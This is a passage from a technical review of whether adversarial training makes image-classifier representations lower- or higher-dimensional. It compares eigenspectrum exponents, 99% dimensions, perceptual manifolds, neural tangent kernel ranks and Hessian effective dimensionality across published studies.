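Schaeffer and colleagues also measured four ResNet-50s from a public library, trained on CIFAR-10 with l2 budgets of 0 (standard training), 0.25, 0.5 and 1. All four had slopes near 4. The networks share an architecture and a source, so this comparison avoids some of the problems with the pairs that Kong and colleagues compared. However, it includes only one network per budget, and Schaeffer and colleagues describe the slopes only as near 4. The comparison is evidence against a large effect of adversarial training on alpha in this layer, but it does not rule out a small one.

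There are only ten classes, so if differences between the class means account for the largest eigenvalues, a fit that starts at the tenth component leaves out those differences. The slope of 4 would then describe how variation within classes falls off across components.

Architecture affected the exponent much more than the training budget did. A small CIFAR-10 network with two convolutional layers had an exponent of only 1.03. Schaeffer and colleagues also tested the four ResNet-50s on a version of CIFAR-10 that retained only robust features, meaning those that still predict the label under attack. The four networks' spectra differed on these images, so adversarial training affected the layer's response, even though the slopes remained similar.

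The small network also shows why a fitted exponent can be a misleading test of smoothness. When Schaeffer and colleagues reduced the images to their first principal component, the exponent was 1.20. This is below the theorem's minimum of 3 for one-dimensional stimuli, even though the piecewise-linear network has a finite slope everywhere. Its exponent was almost the same for four- and eight-dimensional images (1.20 and 1.21), whereas exponents in mouse cortex changed substantially with stimulus dimension.

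### Low dimension without added robustness

Bashivan, Bayat and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Desensitization*, counted dimensions directly. Their method, AFD, tries to make the penultimate layer's activity for perturbed images indistinguishable from its activity for clean ones. It adds a second network, the discriminator, and repeats three updates:

1. Train the main network to classify clean images.
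2. Train the discriminator to tell, for each class, whether the penultimate activity came from a clean or a perturbed image.
3. Adjust the main network's hidden layers so that the discriminator mistakes perturbed images for clean ones.

The reasoning comes from a bound on classification error:

$$\text{error on perturbed images} \;\le\; \text{error on clean images} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d + c$$

Here d measures how well a classifier can separate the two sets of activity, and c is a constant. The first update reduces the clean error, and the other two estimate d and reduce it.

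Bashivan and colleagues expected a layer that ignores perturbations to need fewer directions. They measured the 99% dimension of the 512-unit penultimate layer of ResNet-18s on clean test images. The table sets their counts beside accuracy under AutoAttack, with two accuracies for AFD because they trained two versions with different discriminator losses:

| Training | CIFAR-10: 99% dimension | CIFAR-10: accuracy under attack (%) | CIFAR-100: 99% dimension | CIFAR-100: accuracy under attack (%) |
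|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70 | 0.0 | 376 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 75 | 36.14 | 440 | 18.30 |
| TRADES | 70 | 43.48 | 339 | 21.10 |
| AFD | 12 | 34.46 or 37.33 | 304 | 16.31 or 18.00 |

On CIFAR-10, AFD reduced the dimension to about one-sixth that of the other methods, but it was only about as robust as adversarial training. TRADES had the highest accuracy under attack, with the same dimension as standard training. A large change in either dimension or robustness therefore need not come with a comparable change in the other.

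The choice of attack strongly affects this conclusion. Under projected gradient descent, AFD, the lowest-dimensional network, also seemed the most robust. Its better version reached 59.38% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 53.3% for TRADES and 40.07% for adversarial training. AutoAttack reduced AFD's accuracy by a further 22 percentage points, so projected gradient descent had missed many successful perturbations.

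On MNIST, standard training, adversarial training and AFD all gave a 99% dimension of 9, the value for a full simplex of ten classes. TRADES gave 14. The standard network had no accuracy under AutoAttack, while the other three kept 88% to 91%.

Bashivan and colleagues report these dimensions without error bars and acknowledge that they did not repeat many of their experiments. The difference of 5 components between standard and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 could easily come from different starting weights. The difference of 64 on CIFAR-100 is larger, but its reliability is also unknown.

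The figures for AFD are also inconsistent. The paper's main text gives 6 components for MNIST, 9 for CIFAR-10 and 76 for CIFAR-100, but its table gives 9, 12 and 304. Both CIFAR-10 figures are far below 70. For CIFAR-100, the reduction from 376 is moderate if the table is correct and fivefold if the text is. Since AFD was no more robust than adversarial training on CIFAR-100, the larger reduction would make the mismatch between dimension and robustness even clearer.

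In AFD networks, low dimension accompanied low sensitivity. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, attacks moved the penultimate activity of these networks less, relative to its length, than that of the other networks. But dividing by length can mislead, because adding the same large vector to every response would reduce the ratio, and a change to the final classifier's bias could keep every prediction the same. Such an addition would not affect the distance between responses to different images, which Ismalej and colleagues used.

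The CIFAR-10 dimensions are also hard to reconcile with the slopes near 4. If a spectrum fell with an exponent of exactly 4 from its tenth component onwards, 30 components would be enough to account for 99% of its variance, however large the first nine were. The standard ResNet-18 required 70. Either the ResNet-18 had a much flatter spectrum than the standard ResNet-50, or the ResNet-50's spectrum curved so much that a single slope describes it poorly.

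### Opposite dimensions in Parseval networks

The earliest relevant measurements appear in Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*. Their method limits sensitivity by keeping the rows of each weight matrix W close to perpendicular and of length 1. After each ordinary training step, they make the correction

$$W \leftarrow (1+\beta)W - \beta\,W W^{\top} W$$

where β is a small constant. This multiplies a singular value s by 1 + β − βs², which raises it if it is below 1 and lowers it if it is above 1. With all its singular values near 1, a layer cannot greatly amplify any perturbation.

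Cisse and colleagues compared Parseval, standard and adversarial training on CIFAR-10, in fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 2,048 units. The table gives the components needed to reach 99% of the variance, as a percentage of the units:

| Hidden layer | Standard | Adversarial | Parseval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.6 | 73.6 | 89.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 82.6 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 81.9 |
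| 4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 56.0 |

In the fourth (penultimate) layer, these percentages correspond to about 10 components for standard training, 8 for adversarial training and 1,150 for Parseval training. Parseval and adversarial training gave similar robustness in these fully connected networks, even though their numbers of components differed by a factor of more than 100.

The similar robustness may not hold under a stronger attack. Both the adversarial training, which perturbed half of each batch, and the attack on the finished networks used a single gradient step. In wide residual networks, Parseval training did much worse than adversarial training against the largest perturbations tested, which were about 2% of the image's norm. Accuracy was 67.21% after standard training, 69.10% after Parseval training and 84.87% after adversarial training. The fully connected networks therefore show that high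 dimension is compatible with resistance to a weak attack, but they give less reason to expect high dimension in a network that withstands AutoAttack.

Parseval networks have high dimension partly because of the constraint on their weights. A square matrix with perpendicular rows of length 1 only rotates the activity it receives and leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, so successive layers do not keep stretching a few directions and shrinking the rest. The standard and adversarial networks both used weight decay, which Cisse and colleagues found pushed many singular values of the weights towards zero, especially in later layers. The difference in dimension may therefore be due more to how each method affects the weights than to robustness.

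The difference between standard and adversarial training is small by comparison. After allowing for rounding, the adversarially trained network needed between one and three fewer components than the standard network in each of the last two layers. The calculation did not subtract the mean activity, and this omission could lower all of these counts.

In the fourth layer of both the standard and adversarial networks, the images of a single class needed about 0.4% of the dimensions, or 8 components, which is about as many as the whole dataset needed. A class that had collapsed to its mean would need only one component when the mean is not subtracted. Images within a class therefore still varied, and class means alone do not explain the low dimension of the two networks.

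### How late layers respond and settle

Cianfarani and colleagues compared layers with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two layers treat the same pairs of images as similar. For two tables of activity X and Y with the column means subtracted, the linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}\;\le\;\frac{\sum_n\lambda_n\mu_n}{\sqrt{\sum_n\lambda_n^2\,\sum_n\mu_n^2}}$$

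where λₙ and μₙ are the two layers' eigenvalues and the subscript F denotes the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The upper limit, which follows from a standard matrix inequality, connects CKA to the eigenspectrum. If one layer has 9 equal eigenvalues and another has 36, their CKA cannot exceed 0.5. A value near 1 requires the large eigenvalues to be nearly proportional. A low value does not imply different spectra, because two layers with equal eigenvalues may arrange the images differently.

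The experiments used WideResNets on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50s on two ten-class subsets of ImageNet. In standard networks, neighbouring layers formed distinct blocks with similar representations inside each block. These blocks largely disappeared in adversarially trained networks, where even distant layers were similar. This effect grew with the perturbation budget. The leading part of the spectrum should therefore change less with depth in a robust network, although CKA, the similarity measure used, is largely insensitive to the weak components that determine the tail exponent.

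Su and colleagues found a related pattern, in which variation within classes declined steadily from early to late layers in both standard and adversarially trained networks, but more slowly in the adversarially trained ones. The spectra of a standard network and its robust counterpart could therefore differ near the output even if they were similar in early layers. Consistent with this, Canatar and colleagues found that swapping eigenvalues made a noticeable difference only in the last eight stages.

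Attacks also have their greatest effect near the output. In standard networks, clean and perturbed images produced very similar activity in the early layers (about the first third of the network on the ImageNet subsets) but almost unrelated activity by the end. In robust networks, the two sets of activity diverged only in about the last ten layers. These counts treat convolution, normalization and activation steps as separate layers.

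Later layers also take longer to settle during training. In the WideResNet-28-10, the first two of three blocks were close to their final state after ten passes through the data. The last block kept changing, particularly after about 30 passes, when the loss on perturbed validation images began to rise while the training loss continued to fall. Cianfarani and colleagues conclude that overfitting in robust training mainly affects the deeper layers. A penultimate-layer spectrum may therefore depend on when training stopped, and its dimension may differ between the point where a robust network is most accurate and 200 passes later.

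### Reconciling early and late layers

Kong and colleagues found a slightly larger alpha after adversarial training, whereas Bashivan and colleagues found an equal or larger dimension in the penultimate layer after ordinary adversarial training. The studies differ in depth, measure and dataset, any of which could explain the disagreement.

Layer depth is the best-supported explanation for the differing results. In early layers, losing fine detail would remove weak components and steepen the spectrum. Near the output, greater scatter within classes on test images would add weak components and raise the 99% dimension. Both effects could occur in the same network, and Kong and colleagues found the increase in alpha in the shallow and middle layers. But not every robust network shows the effect near the output. TRADES networks did not collapse even on training images, yet their dimension was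 the same as that of standard networks on CIFAR-10 and lower on CIFAR-100. The effect of scatter on dimension must therefore depend on how many directions the scatter occupies as well as on its total size.

Lower clean accuracy might also increase scatter, because the activity for a misclassified image usually lies far from the mean for its class. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 76.76% after standard training and 56.49% after adversarial training, so part of the rise in dimension from 376 to 440 might come from the extra mistakes. TRADES again complicates this explanation, because its clean accuracy was also low, at 60.32%, but its dimension was only 339.

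The disagreement could come entirely from the choice of measure. Suppose that nine class directions hold 95% of the variance in a standard network, and that the variance of the remaining components, up to the 512th, falls as 1/n. In the matching robust network, the class directions hold 85% and the rest falls as 1/n¹·². The robust network has the larger tail exponent, but its 99% dimension is also larger, about 350 instead of 230, because more of its variance lies outside the class directions. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published both the tail exponent and the 99% dimension for the same layers of a matched pair of networks.

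If the spectra followed a single power law, the measures would agree, and the results for the penultimate layer would contradict those for the early layers. With 512 components, a rise in the 99% dimension from 70 to 75 would correspond to a negligible fall in alpha, about 0.02. The rise from 376 to 440 would correspond to a fall in alpha from about 1.4 to 1.2. Neural collapse makes a single power law an unlikely description of this layer, so these conversions are more useful for judging the size of the differences than for estimating alpha.

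The effects of depth and dataset cannot be separated in the existing measurements, because the comparisons of alpha in early layers used ImageNet, while the comparisons of robust and standard networks in the penultimate layer used MNIST and CIFAR. The number of classes changes how many directions the class means can fill and which part of the spectrum a fixed range of components covers. Even within one study, the gap in dimension between standard and adversarial training grew from 0 on MNIST to 5 on CIFAR-10 and 64 on CIFAR-100.

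No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the dimension counts in a matched pair. *GRAPE* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes close. It computes an effective rank at the output of all eight blocks of a ResNet-18 during adversarial training, and the block with the highest effective rank per hidden channel is widened next. Widening combined with extra smoothing of the training loss raised accuracy under a 20-step attack from 51.70% to 56.94%, but smoothing alone reached 56.05%, so little of the gain depended on the widening. The paper reports the resulting widths and accuracies, but not the effective ranks or a comparison with standard training.

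Their definition of effective rank also differs from the usual one for an eigenspectrum. It uses the entropy of the activity's singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues, so weak components count for more. For 1,000 eigenvalues that fall as 1/n, the usual definition gives 180 and theirs gives about 790. They also compute it on perturbed images, one batch at a time, and the batch size limits the result. Publishing the ranks for every block, both for their network and for a standard ResNet-18 on the same images, would give the first direct test of whether adversarial training changes dimension in opposite directions at different depths.

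## Spectra of input regions, kernels and loss curvature

Some of the strongest claims that robust networks are "lower-dimensional" come from studies that computed spectra for the images a network classifies with confidence, the similarity between the gradients for different examples, or the curvature of the loss as the weights change, rather than for hidden activity. Adversarial training can lower the dimension of one of these spectra while raising that of another or leaving it unchanged.

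### Images that a network assigns to a class

In their 2026 paper, Salvatore and colleagues studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a given class with a probability above 0.9. They call this set the class's perceptual manifold. It can include any grid of pixel values, however little it resembles a photograph. To sample from it, they used gradient ascent:

1. Draw every pixel value at random, uniformly between 0 and 1.
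2. Compute the gradient of the log probability of the class with respect to the pixels, and change the image a little in the direction that raises it.
3. Move any pixel value that has left the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearest limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probability passes 0.9, then keep the image.

For CIFAR-10 they collected up to a million such images and computed the 3,072 × 3,072 covariance matrix of the pixel values. For a standard WideResNet-28-10, the participation ratio of this matrix was about 3,060 in every class, compared with about 10 for the photographs of a class. The most robust networks had a ratio of about 250, averaged over classes. Across 18 networks, the ratio fell clearly as robust accuracy rose, although none of them had been trained to reduce it. An estimate based on the distances between neighbouring samples also fell, but even a million samples gave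 only lower bounds for it.

Salvatore and colleagues found the same trend on ImageNet, using a threshold of 0.8 and only networks with at least 70% clean accuracy. The accuracy requirement makes it less likely that differences in clean accuracy explain the trend. A standard ResNet-50 had a ratio above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs.

Despite the trend across networks, ratios varied widely between classes. One network with a robust accuracy of 43.21% had ratios from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, so its frog manifold was almost as high-dimensional as those of the non-robust standard network. A network with a robust accuracy of 71.07% had much lower ratios in some classes: 140 for horses, 133 for dogs and 80 for deer. Some samples from these three classes looked like the animals, whereas nearly all samples from high-dimensional manifolds looked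 like noise. A network can therefore be considerably more robust while some of its perceptual manifolds still fill most of the available directions.

### What the sampling measures

The participation ratio measures how evenly samples from a perceptual manifold vary over its dimensions, which depends on the sampling method. It does not count the manifold's dimensions in the usual geometric sense. A network's probabilities change continuously with the pixels, so if an image has a probability above 0.9, so do all sufficiently similar images. Every non-empty perceptual manifold on CIFAR-10 therefore has 3,072 dimensions, in both robust and standard networks.

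In a standard network, the samples seem to keep most of the noise they started from. The eigenvalues for standard networks cluster around 0.1, close to the variance of a uniform pixel value (1/12, or about 0.083). A million images of pure uniform noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost exactly the value for the standard network. The ratio may therefore mainly reflect that gradient ascent can make the network confidently classify nearly any noise image as a "cat" or "truck" with a tiny change. This is a form of fragility, but it is weak evidence about the content of the class.

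A test on CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, supports this reading. Salvatore and colleagues sampled images that CLIP matched strongly either to phrases such as "a photo of a bedroom" or to a string of random letters. The participation ratio was above 135,000 in both cases, with no detectable difference between them.

The fixed threshold may also exaggerate the difference between robust and standard networks. On test images that they classify correctly, standard networks often give the right class a probability of 0.95 or more, while robust networks typically give it 0.6 to 0.7. A threshold of 0.9 therefore excludes many ordinary photographs from a robust network's manifold. Setting the threshold relative to each network's usual confidence would show how much of the fall in dimension remains.

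Sampling was also harder in robust networks, and for some of them it required added noise or momentum. It failed completely for two combinations of network and class, including the horse class in WideResNet-94-16, the top network on RobustBench. Horses had one of the lowest ratios in another network, which has 71.07% robust accuracy, so leaving them out may have raised the top network's average ratio.

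### The ellipsoid argument

Salvatore and colleagues argue that high dimension causes fragility, because a set that extends in more directions comes closer to every image. They illustrate this with a solid d-dimensional ellipsoid in D-dimensional space. Its centre and the image are both uniformly random points in the cube of possible images, so each coordinate of the difference between them has variance 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6.

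The ellipsoid has no extent in D − d of the directions, and these contribute (D − d)/6 to the expected squared distance. In the other d directions, the difference has a length close to √(d/6), and only the part beyond the ellipsoid's surface adds to the distance. If R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{distance}^2\big] \approx \frac{D-d}{6} + \max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}} - R\Big\}^2$$

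In a simulation with D = 3,072 and radii between 6 and 30, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones.

However, the distance depends on size as well as dimension. The formula gives a squared distance of about 468 for a ball of full dimension and radius 1, but about 345 for a ball with 1,000 dimensions and radius 13. A real perceptual manifold may also curve, and a curved set with few dimensions can still pass close to every image, as a long thread can wind through a whole room.

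The model also does not cover distances as small as those of an attack. On CIFAR-10, an l-infinity perturbation of 8/255 has an l2 length of at most 1.74, or a squared length of about 3. Even the closest ellipsoids in the simulation were far beyond that. An attack may succeed at a shorter distance because it only has to change the predicted class, not reach a probability of 0.9, but the model does not include the boundary where the predicted class changes.

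The measured distances agree with the argument. The squared distance from random noise to the manifold was near zero for the highest-dimensional manifolds and about 600 for the lowest-dimensional ones. Distances from photographs to the truck manifold were slightly shorter but strongly correlated with those from noise. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the dimension estimates and the distances come from the same gradient ascent. If the ascent barely changes the noise, the samples keep the noise's high participation ratio and the distance is small.

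### Why the manifold does not determine hidden activity

A perceptual manifold can be high-dimensional even if the hidden activity is not. For example, a network with one hidden unit, h = w·x, has one-dimensional hidden activity. If the network assigns an image to a class when h is large, gradient ascent changes each noise image only along w, apart from the clipping of pixel values, so the samples still vary in nearly all 3,072 directions in pixel space.

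The two spectra also describe different images, because a layer's eigenspectrum describes its responses to photographs, while a perceptual manifold consists mostly of noise-like samples. If training changed a network's responses to noise but not to photographs, its perceptual manifolds could shrink while every layer's eigenspectrum stayed the same. The fall from 3,060 to 250 is therefore compatible with Bashivan and colleagues' finding that penultimate-layer dimensions were similar or higher after ordinary adversarial training.

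As robust accuracy rose, the eigenvalues spread over a wider range, and the samples had more of their energy at low spatial frequencies, as photographs do. This fits the evidence that robust networks rely less on fine detail. But even in the most robust networks, the leading directions of the samples matched those of photographs barely better than chance.

### The neural tangent kernel

The neural tangent kernel compares examples by how they would change the network during training. For a network with a single output f and weights θ, the entry for examples x and x′ is

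$$K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x')$$

For a set of N examples, the neural tangent kernel is an N-by-N table. Each entry is the dot product of the output's derivatives for two examples. These derivatives are with respect to the weights, whereas the Jacobian's are with respect to the pixels. If an entry is large, adjusting the weights to change the output for one example also changes it for the other. For a classifier, researchers usually compute one such table per class and average them.

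Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, followed this kernel through 100 passes of standard or adversarial training. They used ResNet-18s, 500 training images from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and three runs per condition. The main experiments limited perturbations to 4/255 in l-infinity, and the CIFAR-10 experiments were repeated at 8/255. Both kinds of training brought the kernel close to its final form within about 30 passes, but the final kernel had a higher effective rank, a measure of dimensionality, after adversarial training. Loo and colleagues note that this may be related to the greater capacity that robust classification requires, but consider the connection unclear.

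The difference did not last in longer training. In *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-18s for 200 passes and cut the learning rate tenfold after 100 and again after 150. For the first 100 passes, the robust networks' kernels had a higher effective rank, as in the earlier study. After the cuts, rank rose in all the networks, and standard training, adversarial training with ten-step attacks and adversarial training with single-step attacks ended with similar values. Of these, only ten-step training kept its network robust on test images. A fourth method, TE, which prevents the loss of robustness late in training, gave a robust network with a lower rank than the others. Li and colleagues conclude that the kernel's effective rank does not reflect robustness. The higher rank in the earlier study may therefore belong to a stage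 of training rather than be a lasting property of robust networks.

A different measure of the same kernel points the other way. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, trained a deep convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. They measured the share of the summed squared eigenvalues that belongs to the 20 largest:

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{20}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i^2}$$

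This share was significantly larger under adversarial training, which suggests a lower-dimensional kernel. The two results can be compatible, because this share, like the participation ratio, depends mostly on the leading eigenvalues. For example, a kernel with 40 equal eigenvalues has an effective rank of 40, and its top 20 eigenvalues account for 50% of the sum of squared eigenvalues. If another kernel has 500 eigenvalues, and the largest holds 30% of their sum while the others share the rest equally, its effective rank is higher, at about 143, but its top 20 eigenvalues account for 99% of the sum of squared eigenvalues.

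The two experiments also computed their kernels on different kinds of images. Tsilivis and Kempe used the current training batch, which consists of perturbed images in adversarial training, so the network and the images changed together. Li and colleagues computed separate kernels for clean and perturbed images and found that the two could behave differently in other respects.

Robustness also probably does not require a high rank. In another experiment, Loo and colleagues froze the kernel after 100 passes and adversarially trained a linear classifier on the gradients that define it. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 4/255, the classifier reached a robust accuracy of 76.15% with the standard network's kernel, which has the lower effective rank, and 57.50% with the adversarially trained network's kernel. However, the attack was projected gradient descent, and they acknowledge that its strength against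 classifiers of this kind is unproven.

Newer theory also leaves open whether the kernel's effective rank rises or falls. *Adversarial LassoNet* (2026) derives a condition under which a small input perturbation raises the rank. The perturbation must add relatively more to the weak directions than to the dominant ones. If it adds relatively more to the dominant directions, the rank falls. Because the result covers only small perturbations, it does not predict how the rank will change over a whole training run.

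### How the kernel relates to hidden activity

The kernel is closer to the eigenspectrum than a perceptual manifold is, because part of it comes directly from the penultimate layer. If the output is a weighted sum of the penultimate activity h(x), its gradient with respect to those final weights is h(x) itself. The kernel can then be written as

$$K(x,x') = h(x)\cdot h(x') + (\text{terms from the weights of earlier layers})$$

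The first term, computed for all pairs of images, gives a matrix with the same non-zero eigenvalues as the penultimate layer's covariance matrix, apart from a constant factor and the subtraction of the mean. If the other terms were negligible, the kernel's effective rank would be close to the penultimate layer's.

The earlier layers can change the rank on their own, though. Suppose that two images produce the same penultimate activity, of length 1, but perpendicular activity of length 1 in the layer before. Suppose also that the connection between these layers is linear and that only its weights and the final weights are trainable. If the final weight vector has length s, the kernel for the two images is

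$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1+s^2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1+s^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The kernel's eigenvalues are 2 + s² and s². Doubling s from 1 to 2 raises the effective rank from 1.75 to 1.96 without changing the activity of either hidden layer. A difference between the kernels of a matched pair might therefore come from the final weights rather than from the hidden activity.

### Effective dimensionality from loss curvature

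A third measure concerns how sharply the loss L rises when the weights change. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to every pair of weights, describes this curvature:

$$H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta_i\,\partial\theta_j}$$

Khachaturov and Mullins (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, computed its eigenvalues from the loss on test images and combined them into a count called effective dimensionality:

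$$N_{\text{eff}} = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + z}$$

For a positive constant z, an eigenvalue much larger than z counts as nearly 1, one equal to z counts as 1/2, and one much smaller counts as nearly 0. The sum is roughly the number of directions in which the data constrain the weights.

They first compared ready-made networks from several families, including ResNet, ShuffleNetV2 and YOLOv8, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. To allow for differences in clean accuracy, they divided each network's accuracy under attack by its clean accuracy. Networks with a lower effective dimensionality generally kept more of their accuracy. The main exceptions were the ResNets on ImageNet and the VGG networks on the CIFAR datasets.

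They then trained a ResNet-18 and two WideResNets with standard training, ordinary adversarial training, TRADES or MART. Some versions also used adversarial weight perturbation, which disturbs the weights as well as the images during training, and some of these used extra data. The standard network without additions had the highest effective dimensionality in nearly all cases. The average reductions from the baseline were as follows:

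| Network | With weight perturbation | With weight perturbation and extra data |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 24.0% | 29.3% |
| WideResNet-28 | 23.2% | 30.4% |
| WideResNet-34 | 19.1% | 31.3% |

These reductions do not isolate the effect of adversarial training on images. Weight perturbation trains a network to keep its loss low when its weights change, so it should flatten the loss almost by design. The extra data may also have an effect.

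Within each architecture, effective dimensionality and relative accuracy under attack were related almost linearly. R², the share of variation that a straight line explains, was at least 0.73. When effective dimensionality was 10 lower, relative accuracy was about 5.5 percentage points higher. But Khachaturov and Mullins removed outliers, mostly poorly trained networks, before fitting the lines, and they do not claim that lower dimensionality causes robustness. A training method that lowers curvature and separately improves robustness would produce the same line.

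Loss curvature can also change while the network's responses do not. In a piecewise-linear network, doubling the weights and biases that feed a hidden layer and halving the weights that lead out of it leaves the output and the shape of the layer's eigenspectrum unchanged. But the loss becomes flatter along the incoming weights and more sharply curved along the outgoing ones, which can change the effective dimensionality.

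### When the measures move in opposite directions

The kernel and the Hessian have the same non-zero eigenvalues, up to a constant factor, when both are computed on the same examples with a squared-error loss and a network that fits its data almost exactly. The effective rank of this shared spectrum can rise while its effective dimensionality falls, because effective rank depends only on the relative sizes of the eigenvalues, whereas effective dimensionality depends on the size of each eigenvalue relative to the fixed constant z.

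Take z = 1 and two invented spectra of five eigenvalues:

| Eigenvalues | Effective rank | Effective dimensionality |
|---|---|---|
| 1000, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 2.5 |

The second spectrum is more even but much smaller. Tsilivis and Kempe found such a difference in size, with the kernel's norm growing orders of magnitude larger in standard training than in adversarial training. Smaller eigenvalues could therefore help explain why effective dimensionality fell in one study while the kernel's effective rank rose in another. The explanation is only partial, because image classifiers usually minimize a different loss and Khachaturov and Mullins used test images, which networks do not fit exactly.

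*The Grokked Illusion* (2026) cites work by Langenberg and colleagues in which adversarial training lowered the effective rank of weight matrices. This alone does not determine the direction in which the eigenspectrum of a layer's representations changes, because that direction also depends on the variance of the layer's input.

The table sets out the direction and strength of the evidence for the three main matrices:

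| Matrix | Change with adversarial training | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel covariance of confidently classified images | Lower participation ratio | Moderate: a clear trend over 18 CIFAR-10 networks and again on ImageNet, but sensitive to the sampling method and perhaps the threshold |
| Neural tangent kernel | Higher effective rank early in training, with no consistent difference later; more weight on the top 20 eigenvalues | Weak: small image samples, and the direction depends on the measure and the stage of training |
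| Hessian of the loss | Lower effective dimensionality | Weak to moderate: one study of several architectures, with outliers removed and weight perturbation behind the reported averages |

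## Experiments that change the spectrum directly

Comparisons of robust and standard networks cannot show whether the eigenspectrum contributes to robustness. If it does, imposing a suitable spectrum without adversarial examples should make a network harder to attack. Since 2018, researchers have tried penalties that push the eigenvalues towards a 1/n decay, penalties that reduce the representation's rank, and training rules that change the spectrum as a side effect. Some of these networks withstood attacks better than standard ones, although different methods had moved their spectra in opposite directions.

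### What a clean test requires

A well-controlled experiment changes the spectrum and as little else as possible. The networks being compared need the same architecture, training data and clean accuracy. They should also arrange the classes the same way in the layer being studied, because moving classes further apart makes it harder for an attack to cross a decision boundary.

The experimenter also has to measure sensitivity relative to the typical distance between the layer's responses to different images. Lower sensitivity is enough to produce robustness without adversarial examples, as Roth and colleagues showed with their Jacobian penalty. A spectrum might improve robustness by lowering sensitivity, but a penalty can also lower sensitivity in ways unrelated to its target spectrum, such as by discouraging large weights. Applying the same penalty with several target spectra would help separate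 these explanations. If every target gave the same gain in robustness, the shape of the spectrum would not be the cause.

Finally, the attacks must be strong and adapted to the defence. A penalty can make the loss so flat or irregular around an image that following its gradient fails to find a successful perturbation, even though one exists. AFD, whose penultimate layer needed only 12 components on CIFAR-10, looked more robust than TRADES until AutoAttack found perturbations that projected gradient descent had missed.

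Even a perfect experiment cannot show that one layer's spectrum fixes a network's robustness, because a simple change of coordinates rules this out. Let h be the activity of a layer, C its covariance matrix and W the weights that read it. For any invertible matrix A,

$$h' = A h, \qquad W' = W A^{-1} \quad\Rightarrow\quad W'h' = W h, \qquad C' = A\,C A^{\top}$$

Rescaling a layer's responses along its components, and adjusting the next weights to compensate, can give the spectrum any shape with the same number of non-zero eigenvalues. The output stays the same for every image, so every attack succeeds or fails exactly as before. Suppose a layer has variances of 100 and 1 along its two components. Dividing the response along the first component by 10 makes the spectrum flat, and multiplying the weights applied to it by 10 restores the output. The same method works in a network whose units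 cannot be negative, though it may require an extra linear layer.

An experiment can test whether pushing the spectrum towards some shape during training leads the network to learn a more robust function. A penalty on the spectrum may fail to make the function more robust because the network meets the target by rescaling its activity and compensating in the next layer.

### A penalty that imposes 1/n

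Nassar and colleagues ran this kind of test on MNIST in 2020. They chose a simple dataset so that they could train with a small learning rate and without other forms of regularization. For a layer of N units, their penalty is

$$R = \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{n=10}^{N}\left[\left(\frac{\lambda_n}{\gamma_n}-1\right)^2+\max\left(0,\ \frac{\lambda_n}{\gamma_n}-1\right)\right], \qquad \gamma_n = \lambda_{10}\,\frac{10}{n}$$

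where β sets its strength and γₙ is the target for the n-th eigenvalue. The target falls as 1/n from the tenth eigenvalue, which is roughly where the power law begins in mouse cortex. The second term penalizes slow decay more heavily, because the smoothness theorem associates slow decay with roughness. An eigenvalue at twice its target adds 2 to the sum, while one at half its target adds only 0.25. The penalty leaves the first nine eigenvalues and the overall size of the activity free.

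Computing all the eigenvalues at every training step would be slow, so Nassar and colleagues used an approximation:

1. At the start of each pass through the data, compute the eigenvectors of the layer's covariance matrix from the full training set.
2. For each batch, measure the variance of the activity along these fixed directions, and treat the results as the eigenvalues.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce the classification loss and the penalty together.

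The approximation is accurate only if the eigenvectors barely change during a pass, so the learning rate had to be small. The number of images in each batch was 1.5 times the number of units in the widest layer.

Nassar and colleagues' first network had one hidden layer of 2,000 sigmoid units and used batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activity over the batch. With the penalty, its spectrum followed 1/n closely. It was also more accurate than an ordinary network under a single-step attack and under a 40-step projected gradient descent attack. The researchers plot accuracy against the perturbation budget, averaged over three random seeds, and acknowledge that the network's robustness was far below that of the best defences.

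The penalized network had a much higher effective dimension than the ordinary one, so the penalty had spread the variance over more components. This is surprising because, under the hypothesis about adversarial training, a robust network should have a steeper spectrum than a fragile one.

### Where whitening and depth mattered

Nassar and colleagues then trained two deeper networks. One was fully connected, with three hidden layers of 1,000 units each. The other had two convolutional layers, of 16 and 32 filters, followed by a fully connected layer of 1,000 units. In some versions of the fully connected network, they whitened the second hidden layer, which rescales every direction to the same variance and so flattens the spectrum.

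| Network | Change to training | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Whiten layer 2 | Lower than ordinary training |
| Fully connected | Whiten layer 2 and penalize layer 3 | No better than whitening alone |
| Fully connected | Penalize layer 3 only | Same as ordinary training |
| Fully connected | Penalize all three layers | Higher than ordinary training |
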